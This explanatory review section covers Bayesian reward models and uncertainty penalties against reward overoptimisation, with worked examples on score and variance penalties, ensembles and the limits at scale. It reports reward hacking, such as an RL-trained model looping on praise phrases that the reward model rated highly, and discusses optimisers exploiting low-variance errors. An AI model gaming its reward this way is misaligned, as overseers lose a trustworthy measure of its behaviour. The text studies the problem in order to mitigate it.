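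Reinforcement learning can go further, because it changes the language model so that strange answers become common. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that was asked to name a company that gives back to its community. After long training, it repeated phrases about compliance, integrity and quality in a loop. The reward model scored this answer 7.1, while a larger model that stood in for human judgement scored it −0.9.

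### Penalising uncertain scores

If the reward model has a Bayesian head or adapter, each score comes with a variance $\Lambda$. Yang and colleagues subtract either $k\sqrt{\Lambda}$ or $k\Lambda$ from the score, where $k$ sets the strength of the penalty. Take two candidate answers and $k = 1$:

| | Score | Standard deviation | Score minus standard deviation | Score minus variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
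| Answer A | 2 | 0.3 | 1.70 | 1.91 |
| Answer B | 3 | 1.5 | 1.50 | 0.75 |

B scores higher without a penalty, but A scores higher with either one. If $k$ is 0.5, B again scores higher under the standard-deviation penalty (2.25 to 1.85), while A still scores narrowly higher under the variance penalty. Someone who wanted only the highest expected score would choose B. The penalty is a precaution against scores that may be high by mistake.

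Under the standard deviation penalty, but not the variance penalty, the choice can also change because of uncertainty that has nothing to do with which answer is better. Adding the same number to both scores leaves the preference formula unchanged, so the training comparisons don't determine the overall level of the scores for a prompt. Suppose this unknown level adds an independent variance of 4 to both answers. The variance penalty then lowers both scores by the same extra amount, and A still wins. For the standard deviation penalty, the standard deviations become 2.02 and 2.5, which gives penalised scores of −0.02 and 0.5, so B wins.

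Yang and colleagues tested the penalties with a reward model of 70 million weights, using Laplace-LoRA to estimate the variance. The model standing in for human judgement had 7 billion weights and labelled the training pairs. A language model of 1.4 billion weights generated 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts. As $n$ grew, the answers chosen by the ordinary reward model kept getting higher scores from that reward model, but beyond some point their scores from the stand-in fell. Penalising uncertainty reduced this problem considerably, and the two penalties worked about equally well.

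An ensemble of reward models, with scores averaged and no penalty, also did much better than a single one. Adding Laplace-LoRA and a penalty to every member improved the results further. But the combined variance in that version is

$$\frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \Lambda_i$$

for $m$ members, which leaves out the disagreement between them. If three members score an answer 1, 3 and 5, each with a variance of 0.3, the formula gives 0.1. The three scores themselves have a variance of 2.7. A penalty that included this disagreement might work better, and would be a fairer test of what ensembles can do.

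The paper's conclusion extends the benefit to reinforcement learning, but its results section covers only best-of-$n$ sampling. In the earlier work it reviews, ensembles of adapters did about as well as ensembles of whole reward models in best-of-$n$ sampling, while ensembles of last layers helped little, which is discouraging for methods that change only the last layer. The review also cites evidence that optimisation can exploit all the members of an ensemble at once.

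More recent reward models put the uncertainty elsewhere. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) treats the reward itself as unknown and infers its distribution from a few demonstrations supplied with the input. It also describes work from 2025 that combined probabilistic heads with ensembles and improved results on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. Higher accuracy on a fixed test doesn't show that a reward model will withstand optimisation, because the test answers weren't selected to exploit that model's mistakes.

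### What alignment researchers hope for and doubt

Some alignment researchers would like a model of human values to give error bars with its ratings. They could use the error bars to choose which situations people should label next, to correct for the bias from picking the highest rating, and to notice when a situation is unlike the training data.

The error bars may become unreliable under optimisation, because a language model trained on a penalised score is rewarded for finding answers with a high score and a low variance. If B in the example had the same features as some highly rated training answer, a Bayesian head would give it a low variance, and the penalty would be too small to discourage it. A separate uncertainty estimate may still be better than the model's own confidence, because the optimiser then has to exploit errors in two quantities instead of one.

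The variance also will not reveal mistakes that all the plausible reward models share, like that of the networks that recognised grass instead of cows. For example, if the people who compared answers tended to prefer longer ones, every plausible reward model will favour length. Representing uncertainty about whether the comparisons measure the right thing would require a different kind of model.

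Some researchers in Bayesian machine learning concede that Bayesian methods have had little effect on large models so far. They argue that this is because most tests use plentiful data and evaluate only predictions. They expect the methods to matter more when data are scarce or when a system must decide what to do or what to learn next. The 2026 benchmark fits that view, since Bayesian adapters helped most with small training sets and in active learning.

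### Long answers and large models

Most of these results come from multiple-choice questions with two to four options. Lin and colleagues also tested language modelling and mathematical reasoning, but there is much less evidence about long free text, which is what people mostly use language models to write.

Averaging predictions is harder for free text than for multiple choice, because averaging word by word can produce answers that none of the sampled models would give. Suppose one sampled model gives a bridge's opening year as 1932 and its length as 500 metres, while another gives 1923 and 800 metres. Averaging the probabilities of whole answers gives each pair of facts a probability of 50%. If the two models' predictions are instead averaged with equal weights at each word, a quarter of the answers will combine 1932 with 800 metres, which neither model would produce. Avoiding this requires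 giving more weight, as the text grows, to the model that better predicted the words so far. Entropy is also harder to interpret for free text, because it can be high when a model spreads its probability over many phrasings of the same answer.

The models were also small compared with the largest ones in use. The adapter studies used models with up to about 30 billion weights, and the reward model that Yang and colleagues tested against optimisation had 70 million. A larger reward model may make fewer mistakes, but a more capable language model may also be better at finding them, so these results don't show whether a variance penalty would help with larger models.
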